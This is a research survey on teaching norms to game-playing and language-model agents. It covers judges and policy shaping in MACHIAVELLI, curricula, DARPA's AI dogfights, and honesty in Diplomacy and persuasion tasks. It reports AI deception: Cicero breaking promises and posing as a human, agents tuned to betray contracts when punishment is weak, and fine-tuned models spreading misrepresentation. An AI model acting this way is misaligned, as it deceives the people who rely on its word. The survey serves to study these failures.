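The researchers compared policy shaping with an ordinary penalty of 0.5 points in the reward. They tried each with the RoBERTa judge and with a perfect judge that read the true labels. The immorality score adds up the seriousness of all harmful acts towards others in an episode:

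| Agent | Immorality | Share of remaining points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| Trained on the score alone | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty, RoBERTa judge | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Policy shaping, RoBERTa judge | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty, perfect judge | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Policy shaping, perfect judge | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 100% |

Policy shaping with the RoBERTa judge reduced immorality by 39% and barely lowered scores. Two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for about half of that reduction. The perfect judge did far better, so the main weakness was RoBERTa's moral judgement, which was only 63.4% accurate on a set of hard moral questions.

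The small loss in points is weak evidence of how much a capable player would lose by following the norm. The trained agent earned under 4% of the points and behaved only slightly worse than one choosing at random, so most of its violations were probably aimless and earned it nothing. The experts avoided most unnecessary harm and still had an immorality score of 14.12. An agent good enough to finish the games would face many more situations where following the norm means giving up points.

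MACHIAVELLI's artificial conscience works in the same way, with separate scores for immorality, harm to others' wellbeing and power-seeking. In Mujtaba and colleagues' ten games, it cut the Q-learning agent's violations from 162% of the random agent's total to 106%, while the Q-learning agent's points fell only from 29.7% to 27.7%. These agents had learned to score well above chance, so this is better evidence that an agent can avoid many violations without losing most of its points.

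### Mixing in a judge after training

An artificial conscience requires a new training run whenever the designer changes the norm. In November 2025, Mujtaba and colleagues proposed test-time policy shaping, which leaves the trained agent alone and adds the judge only when the agent acts. At each scene:

1. The agent estimates the future points from each available action.
2. A function called softmax turns these estimates into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each estimate and divides by the total, so better actions get higher probabilities and all of them add up to 1.
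3. A classifier reads the scene and each action, and scores how likely the action is to involve a particular violation, such as killing.
4. The program reverses the sign of these scores, so that harmful actions rank low, and applies softmax to them too.
5. It mixes the two sets of probabilities and draws an action from the result.

The mixture is

π(a) = (1 − α) P(agent)(a) + α P(judge)(a)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the agent decides alone, and at 1 the judge does. To discourage several violations at once, the program averages the probabilities from several judges.

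Suppose a guard blocks the way to some treasure. The agent can kill him, lie to him or walk away, and its estimates for these are 3, 2 and 1. A judge trained to detect killing gives the three actions scores of 3, −2 and −2. With α at 0.5, the probabilities are:

| Action | Agent alone | Judge alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the guard | 66.5% | 0.3% | 33.4% |
| Lie to the guard | 24.5% | 49.8% | 37.2% |
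| Walk away | 9.0% | 49.8% | 29.4% |

The judge rates killing the guard as almost certainly immoral, but the agent still kills him a third of the time. Unlike a shield, a mixture cannot rule out an action unless α is 1. Even with α at 0.8, the agent would kill the guard about 14% of the time.

### Results in ten games

Training an agent takes several hours per game, so Mujtaba and colleagues chose ten of MACHIAVELLI's 30 test games. They dropped two games with more than 2,000 scenes, then ranked the ten most common violations by how often each appeared in a game's choices and picked games that together covered them broadly. Every chosen game had to contain all ten violations: deception, killing, physical harm, non-physical harm, intending harm, manipulation, unfairness, stealing, spying and trespassing. They also steered agents away from the four forms of power and from reducing others' wellbeing.

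They trained the judges on other games and steered each agent on one attribute at a time. In the table, violations are shown as a percentage of the random agent's. The deception and killing columns give results for agents steered away from that violation, while the points and total violations are averages over agents steered on different attributes.

| Agent | Points | All violations | Deception | Killing |
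|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on the score alone | 29.7% | 162 | 142 | 162 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7% | 106 | 98 | 102 |
| Judge added, α = 0.2 | 19.2% | 106 | 92 | 104 |
| Judge added, α = 0.5 | 15.6% | 100 | 79 | 101 |
| Judge added, α = 0.8 | 13.0% | 96 | 71 | 74 |
| Judge added, α = 1 | 11.9% | 95 | 65 | 50 |

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method improves on training with a norm. It does reduce the targeted violation further, but it also greatly lowers the agent's score. The agent trained with an artificial conscience committed about as many violations as the steered agent with α at 0.2 and earned 44% more points. At the settings that halved killing or cut deception by a third relative to the random agent, the steered agent scored no better than random play.

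The researchers also ran the method in reverse, steering the score-trained agent towards violations. They did this to show that a designer can steer in either direction, but the results also work as a control, because they show how much of the improvement depends on the judge's advice:

| | No judge | Steered away from violations, α = 0.2 | Steered towards violations, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 29.7% | 19.2% | 19.3% |
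| All violations | 162 | 106 | 108 |
| Deception | 142 | 92 | 111 |
| Killing | 162 | 104 | 117 |

Killing fell by 58 points with a judge that discouraged it and by 45 with a judge that encouraged it, so most of the improvement at this setting did not come from moral judgement. This is probably because no action in most scenes involves killing, so the judge rates all the actions about equally and its influence on the choice is nearly random. Random moves interrupt the plans that earn points, which also prevents the violations those plans require. The judge's advice mattered more at higher settings. With α at 0.8, killing was at 74 when the judge discouraged it and 144 when the judge encouraged it.

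### When the judge is wrong

The judges were correct in 88.8% of cases on average, but this figure is misleading because violations are rare. The judge for killing caught 94% of killings and was right 92.5% of the time. Judging by its published scores, only about one in nine of its alarms was correct, and a judge that never raised an alarm would have been right about 99% of the time. Mujtaba and colleagues accept the false alarms because missing a violation is worse in these games, but each false alarm pushes the agent away from a harmless action that may have been the best one.

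The unfairness judge was much weaker. It was right 67% of the time, but only about 1% of its flags were correct. Agents steered by it with α at 0.8 scored 103 for unfairness, slightly worse than the random agent. The deception judge was among the more precise, and at the same setting it reduced the deception score to 71.

In the example with the guard, a judge that failed to detect the killing would give all three actions the same score. The agent would then kill the guard half the time, down from two thirds, even though the judge had provided no information about which actions were wrong. A fall in violations is therefore weak evidence that a judge works, unless the experimenters also test a judge with random or reversed scores.

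### Trading one harm for another

The judge in the example also made the agent more likely to lie, because it checked only for killing. Similarly, in the games, steered agents that did less killing and physical harm tended to do more deception and spying. Mujtaba and colleagues attribute this to scenes that offer a milder violation as the alternative to a violent one. Other harms, such as killing and stealing, fell together.

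Better judgement about a single norm doesn't solve this problem. An agent guided by the true labels for one type of violation reduced that type to between 16% and 44% of the random agent's level, depending on the type, but its total violations were still at 82%. The designer could add judges for the other harms, but would then have to decide how much each harm matters. Mujtaba and colleagues' formula weighs them equally, so a lie counts as much as a killing.

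### Removing or reversing the judge

An agent with a test-time judge returns to its old behavior if someone removes the judge, just as it would if someone removed a shield added after training. Hendrycks and colleagues' agent has a similar weakness, even though its judge was present throughout training. The judge's deduction is separate from Q(s, a), which still estimates game points, so without the judge the agent would choose the action with the highest estimate.

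Mujtaba and colleagues put the agents trained with MACHIAVELLI's artificial conscience through a harsher test by adding judges that encouraged violations. With α at 0.8, deception rose from 98 to 162 and killing from 102 to 163. Agents trained on the score alone reached 159 for deception and 144 for killing with the same judges, so training with the norm gave no visible protection. But the judges had most of the influence at that setting and could have overridden any restraint the agents had learned. As with Sophy, a fairer test would be to continue training without a judge.

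### Whether labels can capture context

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains that each choice in MACHIAVELLI leads to a fixed next scene, so researchers can judge the choice by that scene's labels. These labels record what happened but can miss why. Someone who kills a guard to free prisoners gets the same mark for killing as someone who does it for fun. The definition of deception even includes white lies.

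Hendrycks and colleagues reply that their labels are *pro tanto* judgements, meaning that an act has something bad about it that other considerations could outweigh. Lying to save a life is still labelled as lying, whether or not it was justified. This is a reasonable defence of the labels as a measurement, but it works less well when a judge controls the agent. Deducting 10 points for a wrong that could be outweighed has the same effect as forbidding it, so the agent would refuse to lie even to save a life.

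Their judge also had less context than the labels were based on. It received only the command, so it had to rate "I push button." without information about what the button did. A penalty applied after the action can take the consequences into account, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. Mujtaba and colleagues' judges are given the scene as well as the action, which helps with the immediate situation but not with consequences many scenes later.

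### Language models as players

Researchers now use both sets of games to test language models. In late 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* listed MACHIAVELLI and a harm score from the Infocom games among the six tests in its risk index for leading models.

The harm score comes from Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *TextQuests*, who had language models play the 25 Infocom games for up to 500 steps each. They told the models to finish the game and said nothing about conduct, so any restraint had to come from the models' earlier training. They measured progress by plot milestones rather than points, which means the figures are not comparable with the 2021 results. With the official hint booklets, the models did as follows:

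| Model | Progress | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 21.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68.0% | 22.1 |
| Grok 4 | 61.4% | 31.4 |
| o3 | 60.4% | 17.2 |

These scores date from August 2025, and newer models have since replaced all four. Grok 4 and o3 got about equally far, but Grok 4 did nearly twice as much harm, so o3 didn't behave better simply because it played worse. Some of the harm also seems unnecessary. When Phan and colleagues let GPT-5 play for 300 more steps, its progress rose by less than 5 percentage points while its harm score rose from 21.8 to 34.7.

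A program can also adjust the judges' influence during play. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) has several judges score each action, then penalizes the action according to how far its scores differ from those of a cautious default action. The penalty's weight rises after a violation and falls after a safe choice. On MACHIAVELLI, the method substantially reduced violations while preserving reward, and violation rates closely matched the researchers' targets.

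## Curricula and the case of air combat

A designer has to decide when to introduce a norm, as well as how heavily it should count. A curriculum is a planned order of training tasks that teaches the agent some skills or rules before others. The designer can teach the skill first and add the norm later, teach restraint first and add competition later, or train both together from the start.

The order of a curriculum matters because training does not always find the best policy, and what an agent learns early affects what it tries later. If training always found the best policy, the order would make no difference, because that policy depends only on the reward in force at the end.

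### How a penalty can come too early

Take a racing car that earns 10 points for passing a rival. It can stay behind, shove the rival aside or attempt a clean pass. A shove always works but costs the collision penalty λ. A clean attempt ends in a collision with probability q, in which case the car pays the penalty and gains nothing. The average payoffs are

stay behind: 0

shove: 10 − λ

clean attempt: 10(1 − q) − λq

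A clean attempt is the best choice only if λ is large enough to make shoving worse and small enough to keep trying worthwhile:

| Clean attempts that end in a collision | Penalty must be above | Penalty must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15 | 6.7 |
| 40% | 6.7 | 15 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 40 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 190 |

No size of penalty teaches the clumsiest driver to pass cleanly. With a penalty below 10 points it does best by shoving, and with a penalty above 10 it does best by staying behind, where it gets no practice at passing. This is a reason to teach skill first. But leaving out the penalty would not help, because the driver would learn to shove. It needs an easier task, such as passing a slow car on a wide road, where clean attempts usually succeed.

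A rising penalty is a compromise between the two. Suppose a few shoves are worth 60 points, so it takes a penalty of about 60 to deter them. That penalty would stop any driver who collides in more than one attempt in seven from trying to pass at all. The designer could start the penalty at 10 and raise it as the driver improves. The Lagrangian method also raises its penalty, starting from zero, but it does so in response to violations rather than skill, so the penalty rises fastest when the agent is least skilled. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) instead changes the violation budget during training, on a schedule set by rules of thumb.

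### How competition can erase restraint

Teaching restraint first keeps the agent from getting used to the rewards of breaking the norm. The agent may still learn to break it later if the penalty stops or the rewards grow.

Suppose Pac-Man expects 260 points from stepping onto a blue ghost and 95 from going round it. Training with a penalty of 1,000 lowers the first estimate to −740. The designer then removes the penalty and lets him compete for points. With a learning rate of 0.1, each ghost he eats moves the estimate a tenth of the remaining distance to 260. After 18 ghosts it is above 95, and he prefers eating ghosts to avoiding them.

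Until then, the agent eats ghosts only when it moves at random. If random moves lead it to eat a ghost in one of every 20 encounters, its avoidance lasts for about 360 encounters. If it never moves at random, the avoidance lasts indefinitely, but only because the agent gets no evidence that the punishment has stopped.

Keeping the penalty in place prevents this kind of relapse, but competition can still raise the gain from a violation above the penalty. A collision penalty of 50 points outweighs a shove that gains 10 points against slow drivers, but not one that gains 60 against fast drivers.

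Training an agent in skill and restraint together avoids switching rewards partway through. Gran Turismo Sophy was trained this way, but the collision penalties still made it drive too cautiously until its car control and its opponents improved.

### Curriculum induction

A program can also search for a good training order. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) describe an automatic teacher that rescues a learning agent from danger. They compare the teacher to a parent who fits training wheels to a child's bicycle, later runs alongside and finally lets go.

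The teacher has a fixed set of interventions. Each one specifies the states that trigger a rescue and where the student goes next. The process works as follows:

1. The teacher picks an intervention, and the student trains under it.
2. A rescue earns the student no reward, and the training program penalises it for needing more rescues than the intervention allows.
3. The teacher checks the student's score and its number of rescues. Once both pass set thresholds, it switches to the next intervention.
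4. At the end of training, the researchers test the student without any help.
5. The teacher adjusts its sequence and thresholds, and tries them on a new student.

The limit on rescues keeps the student from depending on them the way some agents depend on a shield. Turchetta and colleagues proved that if the allowed rates of rescues and failures add up to no more than the real task's failure limit, a student that stays within both rates will also stay within that limit without rescues.

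They first tried this on Frozen Lake, a grid where the student has to reach a goal without falling into the water and one move in five goes sideways. A strict intervention sent the student back to the start whenever it got next to the water, with no rescues allowed. Students trained only this way did not explore enough to reach the goal. Lenient interventions moved the student back one step. Students trained with these found the goal but then stopped improving, because they had learned to recover from mistakes in a way the real task doesn't allow. The best curriculum, which the teacher found after training 30 students, began with a lenient intervention and then switched to the strict one.

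The second task was to land a spacecraft on rugged ground that the student could not sense. The "narrow" intervention kept the craft in a small region, which made learning easier. The "wide" one was closer to the real task but harder to learn from. The figures are averages over ten students for each kind of training:

| Training | Successful landings in tests | Failures in tests | Failures per student during training |
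|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow only | 72.4% | 30.0% | 1.0 |
| Wide only | 81.4% | 17.6% | 3.4 |
| Narrow, then wide | 88.4% | 10.5% | 1.6 |
| No interventions | 90.1% | 7.9% | 1,228.8 |

The curriculum made training far safer, but the resulting pilot was no safer than one trained by ordinary trial and error. The same curriculum also worked for students with noisy sensors, who failed about three times during training, compared with 1,652 times without a teacher.

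These results support letting an agent learn under loose rules before tightening them. Like the results from Carr and colleagues' fading shields, they are weaker evidence about norms, because the student gains nothing from a fall or a crash. Turchetta and colleagues also did not keep training their students during the tests, so the tests could not show how long the students would stay cautious under competition.

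### The AlphaDogfight Trials

Air combat is a larger case in which skill came first. In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began the Air Combat Evolution programme to develop AI pilots that human pilots could trust. The programme opened with a competition in simulated dogfights, close-range battles between fighter aircraft. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how eight teams built agents to fly a simulated F-16 fighter.

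The organisers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory also trained their own agents as opponents. They used a curriculum that trained only skill, in which each new version played against earlier ones and the program made the task slightly harder once it won often enough.

The native objective was damage to the opponent. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, give the formula. An agent did damage whenever it kept its nose pointed at the opponent, within a narrow cone, at a distance d of between 500 and 3,000 feet:

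damage per second = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

The damage rate rose from zero at 3,000 feet from the opponent to 1 at the 500-foot cut-off. An agent that flew straight at its opponent at a steady closing speed and kept its aim would do 36% of its damage between 1,000 and 500 feet. An aircraft lost health from gunfire or by dropping below an altitude of 1,000 feet. Pope and colleagues list no deduction for nearly hitting the other aircraft.

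Their own agent, built at Lockheed Martin, came second. It switched between three separately trained policies. One earned extra reward for getting behind the opponent and lost points for getting too close, but only when it was chasing from behind and might overshoot. The other two got no extra reward for getting behind the opponent, and they learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

All three policies had already learned to stay above the minimum altitude. When Pope and colleagues trained the program that switched between them, they included the altitude penalty in its reward again, in case it learned combinations that took the aircraft too low. This precaution is relevant to the order of teaching because restraint that each part of an agent has learned separately may not last when later training combines the parts.

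A small company called Heron Systems won. In the final on 20 August 2020, its agent beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4, then beat a human F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, 5–0. Banger had graduated from the Air Force's course for weapons instructors. DeMay and colleagues attribute Heron's success against the other agents to "aggressive and highly accurate forward gun attacks". In Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*, Heron's engineer Ben Bell said the agent would take a 51% chance of a kill as the aircraft met. He added that Heron could adjust the agent to put more weight on its own safety.

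### Whether human pilots could fly that way

According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, Heron's agent flew straight at its AI opponents while firing, and sometimes veered away within 100 feet of a collision. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI11-214* (2020), the instruction that governed training flights at the time, forbids this in at least two ways:

- An attacker must stop any gun attack at more than 135 degrees aspect inside 9,000 feet. Aspect is the attacker's position measured from the target's tail, so the rule covers attacks from within 45 degrees of the target's nose.
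- Aircraft must normally stay at least 500 feet apart.

Since the simulated gun reached only 3,000 feet, every head-on shot that did damage would have broken the first rule. A pass within 100 feet would have broken the second rule too. The instruction also requires pilots who meet head-on to clear to the right where they can.

However, Heron's agent broke no rule of the competition. The rules for training flights exist to prevent collisions, and they do not apply to a simulator or bind a pilot in actual combat. The trials therefore show what an agent learns when nobody adds the norm to the native objective, and they are not evidence that an attempt to teach it failed.

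In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, a Navy commander explains that training rules prohibit gunshots from the front, so most pilots don't have the habit of taking them. Banger, the human pilot, flew much as F-16 pilots normally do, although the usual rules did not apply in the contest. The commander counted 15 valid uses of the gun by the agent and none by Banger. If the training rules were part of the reason, restraint taught early persisted after it was no longer enforced and put Banger at a disadvantage. But the commander also considers such a shot very difficult for a person, and the agent had perfect information about both aircraft, while Banger relied on a virtual-reality headset.

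### From the simulator to the X-62A

The next stage used a real aircraft, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified for flight experiments. In December 2022 AI agents from four organisations flew it against simulated opponents with simulated weapons, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). One of the four was Shield AI, which had bought Heron in 2021. A safety pilot was on board. The team found that the agents behaved differently in some ways from how they had in simulation.

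The team added at least one restraint after the agents had learned to fight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the agents consistently beat human pilots in simulations that had no rules against overloading the airframe, and that the team added such rules before the live flights. An agent that had won by turning harder than a real F-16 can withstand would have had to give up part of its skill. The magazine does not specify whether the limits went into the agents' reward, where they could change what the agents learned, or into separate software that restricted their commands.

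In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. According to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, the aircraft began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose engagements. In these, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, which is just over a second from impact if that was their closing speed.

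Starting with defence reduced the risk to the pilots while the team found out how the agents behaved in the air. This was an order of testing rather than a curriculum, because the agents had already learned to fight in simulation, over what officials described as billions of runs. The order is therefore not evidence that an agent learns restraint better if defence comes first.

### What the clean record can show

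Officials reported that the agents had followed the rules. The Debrief's *DARPA’s Groundbreaking “ACE” Program and X-62A Becomes First AI-Controlled Jet to Dogfight* quotes Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, as saying there were "no violations of the training rules". Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that a DARPA video made a similar claim about human norms of safe flight.

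By then the Air Force had replaced its 2020 instruction with *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022), which kept the same limits on head-on gun attacks and separation. The closest approach Kohler reports was four times the 500-foot minimum. If the team flew under the standard rules and Valpiani's statement is correct, the agents in 2023 did not use the frontal gun attacks that had won the 2020 trials.

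The cause of the change is much less clear, because several safeguards worked at once:

- The team wrote safety algorithms for the AI pilot, sometimes revising the flight software within a day.
- The X-62A has a system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits to keep the aircraft within safe operation, according to the aviation news service The Air Current.
- The agents had to fly safely in simulation before the team let them fly the aircraft.
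- Safety pilots could disengage the AI at any moment.

Kohler reports that the pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. This is good evidence that nothing went badly wrong, but it doesn't show how often software corrected an agent before a pilot needed to act. Valpiani credited the aircraft's safety features with letting the team take greater technical risks.

The score would help distinguish these explanations, but officials declined to release it, citing national security. Without it, outsiders cannot estimate how much compliance reduces performance or rule out excessive caution.

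The opponents may not have tested the agents' restraint very hard, either. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists "non-cooperative adversaries" among the things the X-62A does not provide. A pilot who keeps to the training rules gives an agent little reason to break them. Researchers could safely run a harder test in simulation. They could switch off the safety software, put the agents that flew in 2023 against an opponent who offers an easy head-on shot, and count how often the agents fire.

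### Later flights

The dogfighting flights continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024). The Johns Hopkins APL announced that Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the cockpit on 2 May 2024 while an AI agent flew.

In September 2024, flights of the X-62A also tested a form of run-time assurance called Guardrails, which blends a pilot's commands with those of a backup controller when the aircraft nears a limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that it passed all 14 tests, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A human pilot flew in every test, so none of them measured how well Guardrails restrains a learned policy.

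## Honesty where persuasion wins

Honesty is harder to check than the distance between two aircraft, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker knows or intends. It can also be a disadvantage in negotiation and sales. With language models, designers can also add a norm by writing it into the instructions.

### Cicero's messages and plans

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for supply centres on a map of Europe. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, and then all move at once. One player's army can support another's attack, so allies are useful, but no agreement is binding.

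Meta's agent Cicero played Diplomacy against people, exchanging messages with them in English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes its two main parts. A planner predicts what the other players will do and chooses Cicero's moves, and a language model writes the messages. The language model learned from 12.9 million messages sent in about 40,000 human games. Lying is common in Diplomacy, so a model that only imitated those messages would have learned to lie.

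To prevent this, the team tied each message to an intent, meaning a set of moves for the sender and the recipient:

1. They trained a model to predict players' moves from their conversations, using only cases in which a lie detector judged the player truthful.
2. This model labelled every message in the training data with the moves that the message implied, even if the player went on to do something else.
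3. The language model learned to write each message from its label, and so learned to write messages that match a given set of moves.
4. During a game, the planner supplied the moves Cicero intended to make that turn, and the language model wrote a message to match them.
5. A filter discarded messages that contradicted the intended moves.

Cicero's training did not reward honesty. Its reinforcement learning covered only moves, so the language model could not learn from it which lies win games. Experts reviewed unfiltered messages from 126 game situations and found 93% consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83% when the model wrote without the intents.

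Cicero played 40 games in an online league and averaged 25.8% of the available score, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. Bakhtin and colleagues describe it as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it negotiated with.

### Why critics still found deception

The survey *AI Deception* (2023) disputes that description. In one game, Cicero made a commitment that, in the survey's view, it never intended to keep. In another, playing as Austria, it attacked Russia after agreeing not to. It also presented itself in a message as a person with a girlfriend.

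Cicero's design left room for all of this. The link ran from the plan to the message, and very little held the plan to what Cicero had already said. The planner recalculated the intended moves whenever Cicero sent or received a message, so a promise could match the plan when Cicero made it and be broken an hour or a minute later. When choosing its final moves, the planner maximised

estimated value + 0.003 × log(probability of the move, given the conversation)

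A move that the conversation made 100 times less likely therefore lost only about 0.014 in this comparison. If the value is a share of the total score, that is just over one percentage point, so the agent would still choose a betrayal that gained two percentage points.

Promises about later turns were tied even less closely to the agent's plans. The planner supplied intents for the current turn, but a model that imitated human players supplied the ones for future turns. The filter for contradictions caught 65% of them in a test. Tying messages to moves also could not make a claim about a girlfriend true, because such a claim isn't about moves.

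Cicero could also mislead by withholding information. Another filter removed messages that lowered its expected score, as telling an opponent about a planned attack would. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the messages Cicero sent contradicted its plans, and they treat these as errors. It's debatable whether a mismatch between a planner and a message writer is premeditated deception, but an ally who relies on the message can lose territory in either case.

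Cicero's success is also weak evidence that honest persuasion wins at Diplomacy. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) covers two dozen games between people and Cicero, with more than 200 hours of human play. It reports that Cicero won through strategy and was poor at both deception and persuasion. Bakhtin and colleagues did not enter a version that was free to lie, so we can't tell from their games whether honesty lowered Cicero's scores, or by how much.

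### Agents that punish broken agreements

Other players can enforce honesty too. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, studied this at DeepMind with Diplomacy agents that exchanged formal contracts instead of written messages. Two agents could agree not to attack each other for a turn under one system, or on the exact moves each would make under the other.

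Agents that could make contracts won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not, as long as everyone kept their contracts. The researchers then introduced "deviators", which accepted contracts and ignored them when another move looked better. The stronger deviators assumed that their partners would keep their contracts and chose the best move against them. They won two to three times as often as the agents that always kept their contracts.

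The researchers tried two defences. Some agents stopped negotiating with anyone who had broken a contract with them. Others, called sanctioning agents, also tried to make the deviator lose. They chose moves that maximised

V(own) − αV(deviator)

where each V is an estimated chance of winning and α sets the weight on punishment. The experiments used α = 1. Suppose a sanctioning agent can expand elsewhere, which leaves it with a 16% chance of winning and the deviator with 20%, or attack the deviator, which leaves them with 14% and 12%. The first option scores −0.04 and the second 0.02, so the agent attacks and gives up two percentage points of its own chances to do it.

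Keeping a contract is the better choice when the sanction lowers a deviator's chance of winning by more than the betrayal raises it. For example, a betrayal early in the game might raise a player's chance of winning from 15% to 20%, but if its neighbours can then reduce that chance by 8 percentage points, it ends up with 12%. In the experiments, deviators won much less often than sanctioning agents when sanctioning agents were in the majority. A lone sanctioning agent has far less power to leave a deviator worse off.

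The comparison is the same as for an ordinary penalty, except that everyone sees the moves, so detection is certain, and the size of the penalty depends on how strong the other players are. Near the end of a game, a betrayal might raise a player's chances of winning from 40% to 55%, while retaliation by its weakened neighbours can lower them by only 3 percentage points.

Kramár and colleagues built an agent to exploit this. It kept every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one exceeded one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate fell below a second. They searched for the thresholds at which the agent won most often against six sanctioning agents. The best version honoured 99.8% of its non-aggression contracts. In games where it broke one, it did so on average on turn 82 of about 101, and it won 53% of those games. With contracts that specified exact moves, it honoured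 99.7%.

This agent had learned the limits of enforcement very precisely, and it decided whether to keep a contract based only on what it would gain by breaking it and how strongly the others could retaliate. Its record could still easily pass for honesty. Overall, it had only 1.7% more wins than the sanctioning agents with non-aggression contracts and 1.0% more with exact moves, so the sanctions removed most of the gain from lying but gave the agent no other reason to be honest.

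The arrangement is also not fully stable. Punishing a deviator hurts the punisher too, so an agent that kept learning could stop punishing or start breaking contracts itself. Kramár and colleagues suggest that repeated games or reputations might help.

### Telling a language model to stay truthful

A customer usually can't tell from a sales pitch whether it is honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over audiences in three such situations: selling products, campaigning for election and attracting likes on social media. They used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which each have 8 billion parameters.

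For each task, the model received factual source material, such as an Amazon product description, a candidate's biography or a news article, along with instructions to write a persuasive and accurate message. The sales agent had to write a pitch "while staying true to the provided description". The campaign agent had to stay faithful to the biography, and the social media agent to the facts.

The audience consisted of 20 personas, all played by GPT-4o-mini. Some came from films, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each persona compared two messages about the same product, candidate or event, gave its thoughts and picked one. El and Zou tried two ways of training on these choices:

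- In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the message that most personas preferred, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. The program discarded the other message.
- In text feedback, the model did the same but also learned to predict what each persona thought of the two messages.

They then tested the models on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles per task. GPT-4o checked each message for particular kinds of misconduct. The table gives the share of messages it flagged, with the change relative to the untrained model in parentheses:

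| Behaviour | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57%) | 1.27% (+40%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6%) | 2.60% (+14%) |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22%) | 7.23% (+27%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) | 6.41% (+26%) |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12%) | 29.87% (+12%) |
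| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6%) | 24.97% (+8%) |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+6%) | 1.86% (+16%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+27%) | 1.37% (+40%) |

Most of the rates rose, but many of the large percentage increases started from very low levels. Qwen's 57% rise in sales misrepresentation is about five more pitches in 1,024 that misrepresented something. Llama's disinformation on social media fell under both kinds of training, even though its posts became more popular.

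El and Zou repeated the experiment with personas defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populism rose again in every case. The other results were much less consistent, and 7 of the 20 rates fell. For example, Qwen's election disinformation fell by 12% with rejection fine-tuning and rose by 8% with text feedback.

The checks were also narrow. For disinformation, GPT-4o checked only for numbers and other quantitative claims that the source material did not contain. It flagged a post that gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article gave at least 78, but it would miss a false story with no numbers. Populist language, such as a promise to "take back" the country, is not necessarily dishonest.

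### How much the dishonesty gained

The title *Moloch's Bargain* refers to a trade of honesty for success, but in some cases honesty fell with almost no gain in success. After rejection fine-tuning, the method that raised misrepresentation most, Qwen's sales pitches beat the untrained model's only 0.08 percentage points more often than chance. Two of the paper's best-known comparisons also combine results from different training runs. The paper pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the rise from Llama with text feedback. Its election comparison pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rises in disinformation and populism.

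After training with text feedback, Llama's pitches beat the untrained model's 5.93 percentage points more often than chance, and people also preferred them in 520 of 925 choices. GPT-4o flagged 2.60% of these pitches for misrepresentation. Even if every flagged pitch would have lost without the misrepresentation, that would account for only 2.6 of the 5.9 points. Unless GPT-4o missed many misrepresentations, Llama gained most of its advantage by writing better pitches, so following the honesty norm might have lowered its win rate only slightly in this task.

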